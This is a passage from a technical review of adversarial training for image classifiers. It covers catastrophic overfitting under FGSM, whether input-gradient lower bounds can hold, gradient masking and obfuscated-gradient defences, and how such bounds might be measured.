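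They also measured the cosine between the loss gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point nearby. If the loss is linear across the permitted region, the cosine is 1 and FGSM is exact. During the collapse, the average cosine fell from 0.95 to 0.05, so the gradient at an image was almost no help in predicting the gradient a short distance away.

Training on FGSM examples can lower the FGSM loss by making the network robust or by bending its loss surface so that the FGSM input is no longer harmful. Bending the surface increases the shortfall, and the FGSM loss does not penalise this increase.

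Wong and colleagues thought that a random start helps by exposing the network to more varied perturbations. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by forcing every PGD training perturbation to a corner of the permitted region, where each pixel moves by exactly ε. Accuracy was 50.64%, against 50.48% for ordinary PGD training, so variety does not seem to matter much. They argue instead that a random start shortens the average perturbation, which makes the linear approximation more accurate, as in the Taylor bound above. Plain FGSM with its step cut to 7/255 reached 45.35%, almost the same as the 45.60% with a random start. With the full step it reached 36.35%, even with early stopping. Training with a random start still fails at larger ε, and at ε = 10/255 its accuracy was again zero.

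Collapse depends on more than the size of dε². On ImageNet, Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw no collapse under plain FGSM training at ε = 2/255 or 4/255, even though dε² at 224 × 224 pixels is about 9.3 for ε = 2/255, three times the CIFAR-10 figure at 8/255. The curvature of the loss matters at least as much, and training can change it within an epoch.

Training on FGSM examples can produce robust networks. Wong and colleagues trained small networks on MNIST using FGSM with a random start, then used mixed-integer programming to compute their exact robustness rather than estimate it with an attack. At ε = 0.1, 96.8% of images were safe from every permitted perturbation after FGSM training, compared with 96.7% after PGD training.

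### Results from 2025 and 2026

Collapse is still a problem in single-step training. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), a study of gradient concentration, combined a random start with a penalty on differences between the network's outputs before and after the gradient step. With a step designed for a general l^p norm, this method reached 49.62% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against AutoAttack. With the FGSM step instead, one of three training runs collapsed.

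*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) provides the most direct evidence about the surrogate itself. When Pan trained ResNet-18 with plain FGSM on CIFAR-10, accuracy against ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% in one epoch. Between two consecutive checkpoints, saved 100 batches apart, PGD accuracy fell from 44% to 11%, while accuracy without an attack rose from 73% to 80%.

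Pan also kept a running average of the weights, which stayed robust, at 44% to 46%. Along a straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones, with the FGSM attack recomputed at each point, the FGSM training loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level, while PGD accuracy dropped by 69% to 77% of its starting value. Two networks can thus have almost the same FGSM training loss and very different robustness. A theorem that starts from this loss can distinguish them only through its other terms, such as the weight norms.

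Researchers have not yet agreed on why training goes this way. Pan describes the weights drifting in directions where the training loss is nearly flat, so nothing pulls them back. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor attack, in which a network learns to respond to a hidden trigger. In this account, the FGSM perturbation acts as the trigger, and the network overfits to it. Both accounts are consistent with a network that handles FGSM inputs well and other attacked inputs badly.

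Remedies have improved a great deal. *SORA* (2026) surveys several families of them, including random starts, adaptive step sizes and extra penalties in the training loss. *FastAT Benchmark* (2026), by Chao Pan and Xin Yao, compares more than twenty fast training methods on identical architectures with the same training settings and no extra data. These are some of its CIFAR-10 accuracies against AutoAttack, with Pan's later method added:

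| Training method | Gradient steps per attack | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Plain FGSM | One | 37.28% |
| FGSM with a random start | One | 43.09% |
| LIET | One | 49.99% |
| NuAT | One | 50.10% |
| Pan's method | One | 50.45% |
| PGD | Several | 44.33% |
| PGD with averaged weights | Several | 50.49% |

Plain FGSM scores above zero here because the benchmark keeps the version of each network that did best against PGD on held-out images, and that version usually predates any collapse. The best single-step methods now match PGD with averaged weights while using less computation, but their developers still use PGD to detect failures. Pan's method collapsed in two of four runs without its safeguard, which checks PGD accuracy after each epoch and resets the weights to their running average if accuracy drops by more than eight points. None of the four runs with the safeguard collapsed,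 though Pan notes that four runs are too few to rule out a failure rate as high as 53%.

### What the collapse refutes

Catastrophic overfitting does not contradict any theorem about the FGSM loss. The collapsed network that Andriushchenko and Flammarion studied still classified 86.7% of FGSM-attacked test images correctly, so a theorem guaranteeing it a low FGSM error would have been correct but no use against multi-step attacks. A developer can infer low worst-case error from low FGSM error only after measuring the gap between them with stronger attacks or bounding it in some other way.

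The collapse does not produce a large robust generalisation gap either, because the gap is zero if PGD fools the network on every training and test image. Bounds on the worst-case loss do not prevent such a network from arising, but they include its worst-case training error, which is 100%, so they would not make it look robust.

A positive κ would not rule out a collapse, because it only sets a minimum length for the gradient, and long gradients can still point in unrelated directions at neighbouring inputs. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, the gradient can change by up to βε√d, or about 1.74β, between an image and the edge of the permitted region. Smoothness and κ together guarantee that the direction stays roughly the same only if κ is well above 1.74β. In the three-layer example, κ is at most 1 and the bound on β is 3, so these bounds give no such guarantee.

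## Whether gradients can be bounded away from zero

Xiao, Sun and Luo describe the gradient lower bound as a strong requirement that is hard to verify, but they do not show that it fails. Starting from the theorem's assumptions, elementary calculus shows how small κ must be for a network that fits its data, and it rules out a positive κ for several natural classes of networks.

### A low loss forces a small κ

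Suppose that the loss is never negative and that its gradient with respect to the input is continuous. Start at an image x that the data source can produce, and move downhill, always directly against the gradient, along a path of length ε. The path stays within distance ε of x, where the condition applies, so the loss falls by at least κ per unit of length. It falls by at least κε in total and cannot end below zero. Therefore

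$$\ell(f(x),y)\;\ge\;\kappa\varepsilon.$$

The condition must hold for every such image, every label and every network in the class, so a single well-fitted image limits κ for the whole theorem. In the CIFAR-10 attacks of Farnia and colleagues, ε ≈ 2.44. If the loss at one image is 0.001, κ can be at most 0.001/2.44, or about 0.00041, so ε/κ is at least 5,900. In the three-layer example with spectral norms of 1, the attack would then multiply the complexity term by more than 17,000.

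We can also choose κ and calculate the highest probability a network may give to a label. Cross-entropy is −log p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the label, so the inequality becomes p ≤ exp(−κε). With κ = 0.1 and ε = 2.44, no network in the class may give any label a probability above 0.78 on any image from the source. For the same ε and ten labels, κ cannot exceed 0.94 even if the network is untrained, because at least one label has a probability of 0.1 or more and hence a loss of at most 2.30.

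Moving uphill instead gives a second inequality. The loss rises by at least κε along a path of length ε, and it was at least κε to begin with, so

$$\tilde\ell(f(x),y)\;\ge\;2\kappa\varepsilon.$$

If adversarial training reduces the worst-case loss to 0.01 on one image, κ is at most about 0.002. The condition is therefore hardest to satisfy for the networks that adversarial training is meant to produce.

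This argument can be avoided because the theorem of Farnia and colleagues does not require the training loss to be non-negative. In a problem with two labels, the attack could use minus the margin as its loss, which has no lower limit and does not flatten out as the margin grows. But developers don't usually train on this loss, and it violates the standard Rademacher bound's assumption that the loss lies between 0 and C. For a loss in that range, the downhill and uphill paths together give κ ≤ C/(2ε).

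### The class cannot contain small networks

Theorists usually define a class of networks by limiting the size of the weights, as Xiao and colleagues do. Any such class contains the network whose weights are all zero. Its output is the same for every input, so the gradient of its loss with respect to the input is zero, and no positive κ can be a lower bound on the gradient magnitude for the whole class.

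Under the theorem's assumptions, the norm of the loss gradient is at most P, the product of the layers' spectral norms, so the class must exclude every network with P below κ, not just that one network. For example, three layers with spectral norms of 0.4 give P = 0.064, which is too small for κ = 0.1.

The remaining class also can't be convex if it contains both a network and the same network with the sign of every last-layer weight reversed. The midpoint between the two sets of weights is a network whose last layer is zero, which the condition excludes. The usual norm limits, by contrast, define convex sets.

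Xiao and colleagues assume nearly the opposite in their own proof. They assume that the class of adversarial losses includes the zero function, which helps them bound the diameter in Dudley's integral. With a smooth, non-negative loss, a positive κ rules this out, because every loss must be at least κε.

None of this makes the theorem of Farnia and colleagues false. Their proof compares a trained network's attacked input only with the attacked inputs of noisy copies of that network, not with the zero network's. One could also restrict the class to networks within the norm limits that satisfy the condition. The theorem would then hold for that class, but using it would require showing that the trained network belongs to the class, which means checking the gradient even near images that nobody has collected.

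### Confident predictions have small gradients

The path argument needs the condition to hold throughout a ball around each image. With cross-entropy, a simpler problem arises at the image itself.

For two labels, cross-entropy reduces to the logistic loss. By the chain rule, the length of its gradient at margin m is

$$\|\nabla_x\ell\|_2=\frac{1}{1+e^{m}}\,\|\nabla_x m\|_2.$$

The first factor shrinks exponentially as the margin grows. The last column of the table shows how long the margin's gradient would have to be for the loss gradient to reach length 0.1.

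| Margin | Logistic factor | Margin gradient needed for κ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.0067 | 15 |
| 10 | 0.000045 | 2,200 |
| 20 | 0.0000000021 | 49 million |

Scaling up the weights increases the margin and its gradient together, but the loss gradient soon shrinks because the loss's derivative decays exponentially as the margin grows. The earlier linear classifier with weights (3, −2, 0.5) has a margin of 1.5 at x = (1, 1, 1), and its loss gradient there has length 0.66. Multiplying the weights by 10 leaves every prediction unchanged and raises the margin to 15. The loss gradient then has length 0.000011, about 60,000 times shorter.

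Training pushes in this direction. Farnia and colleagues note that under cross-entropy the weights can grow arbitrarily large if training continues. Their spectral cap stops that growth but still allows confident predictions. By their figures, an average CIFAR-10 image has length about 49. Even with P = 1, the general limits on the network allow two scores to differ by as much as 69 on such an image.

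With several labels, the gradient of cross-entropy has length at most √2(1 − p)P, where p is the probability the network assigns to the label used in the loss. If P = 1 and the correct label's logit exceeds each of the nine others by at least 10, then 1 − p is at most 0.00041 and the gradient's length is at most 0.00058. The condition covers every label, including one that the network wrongly favours, so any confident prediction forces κ to be small.

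### Flat regions and kinks in ReLU networks

In *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, Daniely and Schacham (2020) write the gradient of a random ReLU network as a product of its weight matrices, with the columns for inactive units (those with negative inputs) set to zero. If every unit in one layer is inactive at some input, the product is zero and the network is flat around that input.

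Such a network is easy to build. Pixel values are never negative, so if every first-layer weight is negative and there are no biases, every first-layer unit is inactive on every image that is not completely black. The network therefore gives the same output for all these images. Unlike the zero network, it can have spectral norms of any size, so requiring P to be large does not exclude it.

The smooth activations that Farnia and colleagues require avoid exactly flat regions of this kind, but their slopes can still be very close to zero. The ELU has slope eᵗ at a negative input t, which is about 0.000045 at t = −10. If every unit in one layer receives an input of −10 or less, the loss gradient is at most about 0.000045P.

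Kinks can also make the condition easier to satisfy. The function |x| has its minimum of zero at x = 0, where it has no gradient, and its slope has size 1 everywhere else. A downhill path stops at the kink. A loss built from ReLU units can therefore be zero at some inputs and still satisfy the gradient bound almost everywhere.

Unfortunately, the proof needs the gradient to change gradually as well as to stay long. Suppose the loss is

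$$\max(\theta-x,0)+2\max(x-\theta,0),$$

where θ is a weight, and let x = 0 and ε = 0.5. The slope is −1 to the left of θ and 2 to the right, so κ = 1 holds everywhere except at the kink. For θ = 0.001, the slope at x = 0 is −1, and FGM moves the input to −0.5, where the loss is 0.501. For θ = −0.001, the slope is 2, and FGM moves the input to 0.5, where the loss is 1.002. A change of 0.002 in one weight has doubled the FGM loss. Dividing the change in the gradient by κ is no help when the gradient itself can jump by 3.

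### A lower bound on every coordinate

For the sup-norm attack that Gao studies, the proof's comparison of nearby networks works if every coordinate of the gradient has absolute value at least κ. This stronger condition has a surprising consequence when the gradient is also continuous.

The inputs that the attacker may reach from x form a box. If a partial derivative of the loss were positive at one point in the box and negative at another, it would have to be zero somewhere on the line between them. The condition rules this out, so each partial derivative keeps the same sign throughout the box, and the loss either only rises or only falls as any one coordinate increases.

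FGSM is then exactly optimal. Any permitted input can be turned into the FGSM input by moving its coordinates, one at a time, to the ends of their ranges that FGSM would choose. No move lowers the loss, so no permitted input has a higher loss than the FGSM input. The shortfall between the FGSM loss and the worst-case loss is therefore zero. A theorem about the surrogate is also a theorem about the real robust generalisation gap, and the objection that FGSM is only one possible attack no longer applies.

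Only a very restricted class of functions satisfies the condition. If it holds on a connected domain that contains all the data, such as the set of all possible images, each partial derivative has the same sign throughout that domain. Brightening a given pixel must then either raise the loss for the label "cat" in every image or lower it in every image.

The condition can make even a tiny problem unsolvable. In one example, the input has two pixels, each either 0 or 1, and the correct label is +1 when exactly one of them is 1. If a network classifies all four cases correctly, its loss for the label +1 must fall as the input goes from (0, 0) to (1, 0) and rise as it goes from (0, 1) to (1, 1). Only the first pixel increases in each case, so the partial derivative of the loss with respect to that pixel must change sign, and no network that satisfies the condition on the whole square can solve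 the problem. If the data instead fall into clusters whose permitted regions do not touch, and the condition applies only in those regions, the signs may differ from one cluster to another.

The assumption can also restrict the class of networks. Suppose any network in the class can be turned into any other by changing the weights continuously without leaving the class, and the gradient varies continuously with the weights. Then the gradient at a given image and label has the same signs for every network, so FGSM applies the same perturbation whichever network it attacks. Adversarial training would amount to ordinary training on images altered in advance.

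The limit on κ is also tighter. Moving each of the d coordinates downhill by ε lowers the loss by at least κdε, and the loss cannot fall below zero, so κ is at most the starting loss divided by dε. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, dε is about 96, so if the loss at one image is 0.001, κ can be at most about 0.00001.

These conclusions do not carry over to a lower bound on the gradient's Euclidean length, which lets individual coordinates change sign.

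### Large gradients in random networks

The best theoretical support for a gradient lower bound comes from networks with random weights. Daniely and Schacham consider ReLU networks of fixed depth with independent Gaussian weights, in which each layer is much narrower than the one before. For any fixed input of length √d, with high probability over the weights, the gradient of the network's output is longer than some positive constant throughout a ball around the input whose radius grows like √(log d).

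Their proof tracks which units are active. At a typical input, a fixed fraction of the units in each layer receive clearly positive values, and a small change to the input can switch off only a few of them. Each weight matrix reduces the dimension so much that it can still produce outputs in every direction without a large share of its columns. The product of the matrices therefore cannot come close to zero.

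*A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (Bubeck et al., 2021) allows the hidden layer to be wider than the input. In its model, the squared length of the gradient is close to the average squared slope of the hidden units. With ReLU, about half of the units are active, so that average is about 1/2 and the gradient has length about 0.71. For a very wide ReLU layer and d = 3,072, the paper's explicit inequality gives a length of at least 0.55 with 99% probability at any given input.

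The guarantee weakens with depth. Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, prove a lower bound of 1/2^(k+1) for k hidden layers, again at a fixed input and with high probability. The bound is 0.0625 for three hidden layers and about 0.0005 for ten. They also show that if depth can grow as a power of d, a random network can compute an almost constant function.

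These results all concern the gradient of the output, but the loss gradient of a random network is usually large too, because the network's outputs are still small. In the wide two-layer ReLU model, the output at an input of length √d typically has magnitude around 0.7. Even for the label the network predicts, the logistic factor is then about 0.33 and the loss gradient about 0.23. If training raises the margin to 10, the logistic factor falls to less than 1/7000 of its earlier value.

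The three papers aim to explain why random networks are so easy to fool, and large gradients are part of the explanation. If the output is moderate and the gradient is large and nearly constant, a short step along the gradient changes the sign of the output. Bubeck and colleagues show that the required step length does not grow with d, while the input's length is √d, or about 55 for d = 3,072. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) extends this kind of result to other activations, showing that a relatively tiny change to the input flips the sign of a random two-layer network's output. The condition is therefore best supported for networks that are not robust.

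### One input at a time, or all inputs at once

Most of the probabilistic results fix an input and then draw the weights, whereas the κ condition requires the gradient to be large at every relevant input for every network in the class.

A positive lower bound on gradient size can hold with 99% probability at each point and still have no chance of holding at all points together. One example is the random function cos(x − θ), with θ drawn uniformly from 0 to 2π. At any fixed x, its slope has size at least 0.0157 with 99% probability, but for every θ the slope is zero at x = θ.

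A finite training set is not the main difficulty, because the inequality of Bubeck and colleagues depends only weakly on the permitted chance of failure. If we divide a 1% chance of failure among 50,000 images, the output gradient of a very wide ReLU layer with d = 3,072 has length at least 0.44 at all of them with 99% probability. This calculation requires the images to be independent of the random weights, as they are before training.

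Bounding the gradient at the inputs between and around those images is harder, because there are infinitely many of them. One can check a fine grid of points and show that the gradient changes little between neighbours, but the number of points grows exponentially with the dimension. Bartlett and colleagues need only modest widths for their bound at one input. To bound the gradient throughout a ball around that input, they assume in their published proof that every layer is wider than the logarithm of the largest width raised to the power of 240 times the number of hidden layers. No practical network is nearly wide enough, although a more careful proof might require much less width.

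The size of the region matters as well. Bubeck and colleagues show that the function is nearly linear at distances much smaller than √d, but warn that the landscape "might be very complicated" at distances comparable to √d. Farnia and colleagues attacked CIFAR-10 with perturbations whose length was 5% of the average image's. A theorem about the limit of large d does not settle whether 5% is small enough for the function to be nearly linear.

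*Upper and lower bounds for the Lipschitz constant of random neural networks* (2023) bounds the largest gradient of a random ReLU network over every possible input. The κ condition would require a similar result for the smallest gradient, which can be zero if the network has flat regions.

Another problem is that training uses the images to choose the weights, so it may well produce networks that a random draw almost never would. A guarantee that covers 99.99% of random networks need not cover any of these. Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether networks that start with random weights remain nearly linear after training.

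## What measured gradients and gradient masking show

For trained networks, the main evidence that gradients stay away from zero is a plot by Farnia and colleagues. They trained AlexNet on CIFAR-10 with a cap on its spectral norms and plotted the Euclidean length of the loss gradient across the training images. They call the lengths "nicely distributed" and take the plot to suggest that the κ condition holds for spectrally normalised networks.

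Cross-entropy gradients shrink as predictions become more confident, and capping a network's spectral norms makes it harder for the network to push its scores apart. At the training images, the capped networks' gradients are therefore probably large enough that a slight change in the weights won't reverse the direction of the FGM step.

The plot leaves most of the condition untested, since it also covers other images, perturbed inputs, wrong labels and every other network in the class. Checking just the nine wrong labels for each of the 50,000 training images would require computing 450,000 gradients.

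The smallest gradient length is hard to read from a plotted distribution. If a histogram's bars are 0.01 wide, gradients of length 0.009 and 0.000009 fall in the same bar, although ε/κ is a thousand times larger for κ = 0.000009 than for κ = 0.009.

### Gradients that round to zero

Gradient masking occurs when adversarial examples exist but a network's gradients do not lead to them. In its simplest form, the gradient is so small that the computer stores it as zero.

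This happened with a defence called defensive distillation. A classifier converts its scores, or logits, into probabilities with the softmax function. Defensive distillation divides the logits by a temperature, such as 100, during training but not when the network is in use. The network learns to produce logits about 100 times larger to offset the division, so its predictions are extremely confident in use. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, found that the absolute values of a distilled network's logits added up to 482 on average, compared with 5.8 for an ordinary network. The loss gradients were almost always zero in 32-bit arithmetic, so FGSM usually had no gradient signs to use.

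Distilled networks still had adversarial examples, and Carlini and Wagner's attacks, which use the logits instead of the probabilities, found them every time. On CIFAR-10, the average Euclidean length of the change these attacks needed rose only from 0.33 to 0.60 with distillation. Dividing the logits by the temperature again avoids the rounding for one older attack, but FGSM still failed, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why. Rounding may therefore not have been the only obstacle.

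Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, trace the problem to the formula for the cross-entropy gradient. If zᵢ is the logit of label i and pᵢ its probability, then

$$\nabla_x\ell=-(1-p_y)\,\nabla_x z_y+\sum_{i\ne y}p_i\,\nabla_x z_i.$$

As the probability of the correct label y approaches 1, every coefficient in this formula approaches zero. In one published CIFAR-10 defence, Croce and Hein found that almost every coordinate of the gradient was exactly zero, which made PGD ineffective. Dividing all the logits by a constant restored the gradients without changing any prediction, and gave a much more accurate estimate of the network's robustness.

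κ therefore depends on the scale of the logits, even though that scale does not affect the network's decisions. In the earlier linear example, multiplying the weights by 10 made the loss gradient about 60,000 times shorter. The FGM step in that example stays the same in exact arithmetic, because rescaling the weights changes the gradient's length but not its direction.

### Zero gradients in networks without a defence

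Gradients can also round to zero in undefended networks. In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to tell filled bubbles from empty ones on scanned US ballots. They attacked each network on 500 filled and 500 empty bubbles that it had classified correctly. For a ResNet-20 trained only on clear marks, every coordinate of the gradient was zero at the first attack step on all 1,000 images. A linear classifier had no zero gradients on the same kind of image.

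The task is so easy that the ResNet-20 gives its chosen label a probability that rounds to 1. When Mahmood and colleagues added ambiguous marks to the training data, the number of zero gradients on clear marks fell from 1,000 to 179.

They worked through the arithmetic for two similar-looking grey patches. The logits of the two labels differed by 97.8 for the first patch, which gave the wrong label a probability of about 3.4 × 10⁻⁴³, and by 36.6 for the second, which gave it a probability of about 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁶. The smallest number that 32-bit arithmetic stores at full precision is about 1.2 × 10⁻³⁸. The first patch therefore had a computed gradient of zero, while the second had a gradient that an attacker could use.

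The two patches are almost equally bad for the generalisation bound, because the bound depends on the length of the loss gradient, while FGSM uses only its signs. The theorem assumes exact arithmetic, in which neither patch's gradient is zero. But if the margin's gradient has length 1, the usable loss gradient has length 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁶. With ε = 1, ε/κ is then at least 7.7 × 10¹⁵.

Mahmood and colleagues avoided the rounding by attacking the difference between the two logits instead of the cross-entropy. The table shows the accuracy of the ResNet-20 trained on clear marks under the same multi-step attack with each loss.

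| ε | Attack on cross-entropy | Attack on logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 100% | 100% |
| 16/255 | 100% | 99.5% |
| 32/255 | 100% | 92.1% |
| 64/255 | 100% | 50.0% |
| 255/255 | 100% | 0% |

At ε = 255/255 the attacker may replace the whole image, so 100% accuracy must mean that the attack has failed. At ε = 64/255 the attack misses adversarial examples for half of the images because the gradients are zero. At ε = 8/255 the attack on the logits finds no adversarial examples either, so there is no sign of masking. The gradient at the original image does not depend on ε, so it is the same in every row. A zero gradient rules out a positive κ at every ε, but whether it masks adversarial examples depends on ε.

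### Small gradients in robust networks

A network can have a small gradient because it really is robust. If its output stays constant throughout the permitted region around an image, the gradient is zero there and no attack can succeed.

Adversarial training seems to reduce the size of input gradients. In *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026) trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with several values of ε and measured the sum of the absolute values of the input gradient's coordinates. The average over the test images was significantly lower after adversarial training than after ordinary training, even for small ε, where accuracy on unattacked images was about the same. Adversarially trained ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet showed the same pattern.

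Lunk and colleagues also offer a theoretical explanation for ReLU networks with one hidden layer. They study an objective closely related to adversarial training, in the limit where the network and the dataset grow and ε shrinks at a suitable rate. The trained networks then approach a classifier that, among the most accurate ones possible, has the smallest combination of average gradient norm and weight complexity. For sup-norm attacks, this gradient norm is the sum of the coordinates' absolute values, and penalising it tends to set coordinates to zero. Lunk and colleagues expect the gradient to be zero at many data points and to have few non-zero coordinates at the rest, which lie close to the decision boundary.

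That expectation is their interpretation of the penalty, and the theorem does not prove it. If it is right, the κ condition fails at exactly the images the network handles best. The sparse gradients near the boundary are also a problem for FGSM's sign step, because the proof for that case requires every gradient coordinate to have size at least κ. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, larger ε in sup-norm training made the gradients sparser, while training against Euclidean attacks did not.

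Fitting the training data closely also shrinks the gradients. *The Easy Path to Robustness* reproduces a lemma that limits the size of the input gradient by that of the weight gradient, the one that training uses to update the network. *The Easy Path to Robustness* (2025) states it for batches of images, but the idea is easiest to see for one image x and a fully connected first layer W₁. Let v be the gradient of the loss with respect to W₁x. The weight gradient is vxᵀ, whose Frobenius norm is ‖v‖₂‖x‖₂, and the input gradient is W₁ᵀv, whose length is at most ‖W₁‖₂‖v‖₂. Therefore

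$$\|\nabla_x\ell\|_2\;\le\;\frac{\|W_1\|_2}{\|x\|_2}\,\|\nabla_{W_1}\ell\|_F.$$

When a network fits a training image almost perfectly, the weight gradient for that image is usually close to zero, and the input gradient must then be close to zero too. For example, a weight gradient of 0.01 limits the input gradient to about 0.0003 if the first layer has spectral norm 1.6 and the image has length 49, the CIFAR-10 average in the experiments of Farnia and colleagues.

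Gradient length by itself is a poor measure of robustness. Xu and Zhang (2024), in *Understanding Adversarially Robust Generalization via Weight-Curvature Index*, note that penalising long gradients can make networks more robust, but cite later findings that shorter gradients do not always improve robustness.

### Long gradients that point the wrong way

A network can also mask its adversarial examples while its gradients stay large. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) studied an Inception v3 network that Kurakin and co-authors had earlier trained on ImageNet with single-step adversarial examples. Its average gradient length was 0.17, compared with 0.10 for the ordinary version. Yet the cosine between its single-step and multi-step perturbations was 0.02, down from 0.13 in the ordinary version, so the gradient at an image was almost useless for predicting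 the perturbation a stronger attack would find. The linear approximation failed a short distance from each image because the loss curved sharply there.

Perturbations made for a different network, Inception v4, fooled the single-step-trained network on 36.3% of test images, while single-step perturbations made for the network itself fooled it on only 26.6%. An attacker who can see a network's weights should do better than one who cannot, so this reversal is a sign of gradient masking. Catastrophic overfitting, described earlier, is an extreme form of masking.

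An average of 0.17 does not show that the network satisfies the κ condition, since some gradients may be much shorter. But a simple example shows that a network could satisfy it and still mislead the attack. Suppose the loss near x = (0, 0) is

$$1+x_1+10x_2^2,$$

and let ε = 0.5 under the Euclidean norm. The first coordinate of the gradient is always 1, so κ = 1 holds everywhere. At x the gradient is (1, 0), and FGM moves the input to (0.5, 0), where the loss is 1.5. The worst input is close to (0.05, 0.5), where the loss is about 3.5. FGM overlooks the second coordinate because the loss is flat in that direction at x and only becomes steep further away.

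Detecting this kind of failure requires measuring the gradient's direction as well as its length. *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (2026) reports the average gradient length and, separately, how much the gradient's direction varies when small random noise is added to the input. In the example above, the length never falls below 1, but the direction turns by about 63 degrees when x₂ changes from 0 to 0.1.

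### Obfuscated gradients in published defences

Some defences interfere with gradients by design. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences accepted at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations. All nine papers argued that their methods withstood attackers with full access to the network, but none offered a proof. Seven of the defences relied on what the paper calls obfuscated gradients. New attacks defeated six of these completely and one partially.

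Three of the seven defences had shattered gradients, which are missing or incorrect. One of these, thermometer encoding, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes six ones followed by four zeros. A slight change in the pixel usually leaves the row unchanged, so the exact gradient is zero except at the thresholds, where it does not exist. Athalye and colleagues replaced the encoding's steps with smooth ramps only when computing the gradient. Their attack reduced the network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031 to zero, compared with 50% under the attack the defence's designers had used.

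One of the two defences that used randomness resized and padded each image at random, so the gradient changed on every run. The designers' strongest attack had left 32.8% accuracy on ImageNet, but an attack that averaged the gradient over many random transformations reduced accuracy to zero. A lower bound on gradient length is not much help here. If the gradient is +1 in half of the runs and −1 in the other half, its length is always 1, but the gradient of the average loss is zero.

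The remaining two defences passed each image through a long computation before classifying it, which can make gradients vanish or explode.

Seven of the nine methods showed gradient masking, but several were designed in ways that disrupt gradients, so this proportion does not indicate how common masking is in ordinary networks. Adversarial training with PGD was one of the two methods that showed no sign of masking, which supports the view that the small gradients Lunk and colleagues measured come at least partly from real robustness.

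Researchers still use the comparison with transferred attacks to check for masking. *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) reports this comparison for a network trained without computing input gradients. Adversarial examples made for other networks were considerably less effective against it than examples made for it directly, as one would expect without masking. The comparison does not measure κ, because a network can pass it and still have gradients close to zero.

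### How each failure affects the bound

Masking and the κ condition are separate issues, so a network can have a problem with only one of them. In the table, a "useful" κ is large enough to keep the bound from exploding, which excludes values like 10⁻¹⁶.

| Gradient | Useful κ? | Masking? | Effect on the FGM bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near zero, with adversarial examples within ε | No | Yes | The bound is enormous or undefined |
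| Near zero, with no adversarial examples within ε | No | No | The bound is just as large, although the network is robust there |
| Long, but the loss curves sharply | Possible | Yes | The bound may be moderate, but the FGM loss is far below the worst case |
| Zero except at jumps | No | Yes | The theorem does not apply |
| Different on every run | Possible on each run | Yes | The theorem covers only networks with a fixed output for each input |

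The two rows for near-zero gradients are hard to tell apart in practice. A researcher who finds very short gradients has to run an attack that does not depend on them, such as one based on logits, to learn whether the network is robust. The bound does not help, because it is equally large for a well-trained robust network and for one that merely rounds its gradients to zero.

### Measuring κ for a trained network

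To estimate κ, one would fix a trained network and a loss, compute the input gradient for every label at many images, and record the smallest gradient length. The pixel scale must also be fixed, because changing the pixel range from 0–1 to 0–255 makes every gradient 255 times shorter. This makes gradient lengths from different papers hard to compare. Higher-precision arithmetic helps distinguish zero gradients from tiny ones.

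κ cannot exceed the length of any gradient that the condition covers, so the shortest one measured is an upper limit on κ. If three images give gradient lengths of 0.8, 0.3 and 0.05, κ is at most 0.05. A fourth image with a length of 0.002 would lower the limit to 0.002. Further measurements cannot raise the limit.

Few published measurements are designed to find the minimum gradient length. *DRIFT* (2025), which proposes a defence for image classifiers, reports gradient lengths for the vision transformer ViT-B/16 on a subset of ImageNet. The median was 1.67, and 90% of the lengths lay between 0.44 and 5.72. These figures are good evidence against widespread vanishing gradients, which the measurement was meant to check for. But 5% of the images had gradients shorter than 0.44, and the percentiles do not show how much shorter.

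*DRIFT* also compares the gradients with the actual change in the loss over steps of length 0.01 or less, and the two agree closely, so the gradients are accurate very near each image. A sup-norm attack with ε = 4/255 can move a 224 × 224 colour image by a Euclidean distance of about 6.1, which is about 600 times the longest step tested. The loss could still curve sharply within the range of the attack.

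A larger sample puts a tighter limit on the share of images with short gradients, but it cannot show that there are none, and the κ condition allows no exceptions. If none of 10,000 randomly chosen held-out images has a gradient shorter than 0.05, one can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.03% of such images do.

The condition also covers the region around each image, where one can search for shorter gradients by moving the input in directions that reduce the gradient's length. This search needs second derivatives, which an extra pass of backpropagation can supply. For a smooth, non-negative loss, the earlier inequality κ ≤ ℓ/ε is a quicker check. With ε = 2.44, a loss of 0.01 at an image limits κ to about 0.004, even if the gradient at that image has length 0.05.

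Proving a positive lower bound on κ is much harder. The smoothness constant β limits how fast the gradient can shrink, so a gradient of length 0.1 cannot reach zero within a distance of 0.1/β. In the three-layer example with spectral norms of 1, the bound on β is 3, so this distance is about 0.033. Covering the region of radius 2.44 around a single CIFAR-10 image would take more than 10⁵⁷⁰⁰ balls of that radius.

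Checking one network completely would still leave the rest of the class untested. Retraining from different random weights gives more networks to measure, and each one can only lower the estimate of κ.

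## Weaker conditions that keep a gradient-based surrogate

The FGM proof uses κ only to stop the attacked input from jumping when the weights change slightly. A different attack might avoid the jump, and a proof might still work if the gradient is small at a few inputs.

### A plain gradient step

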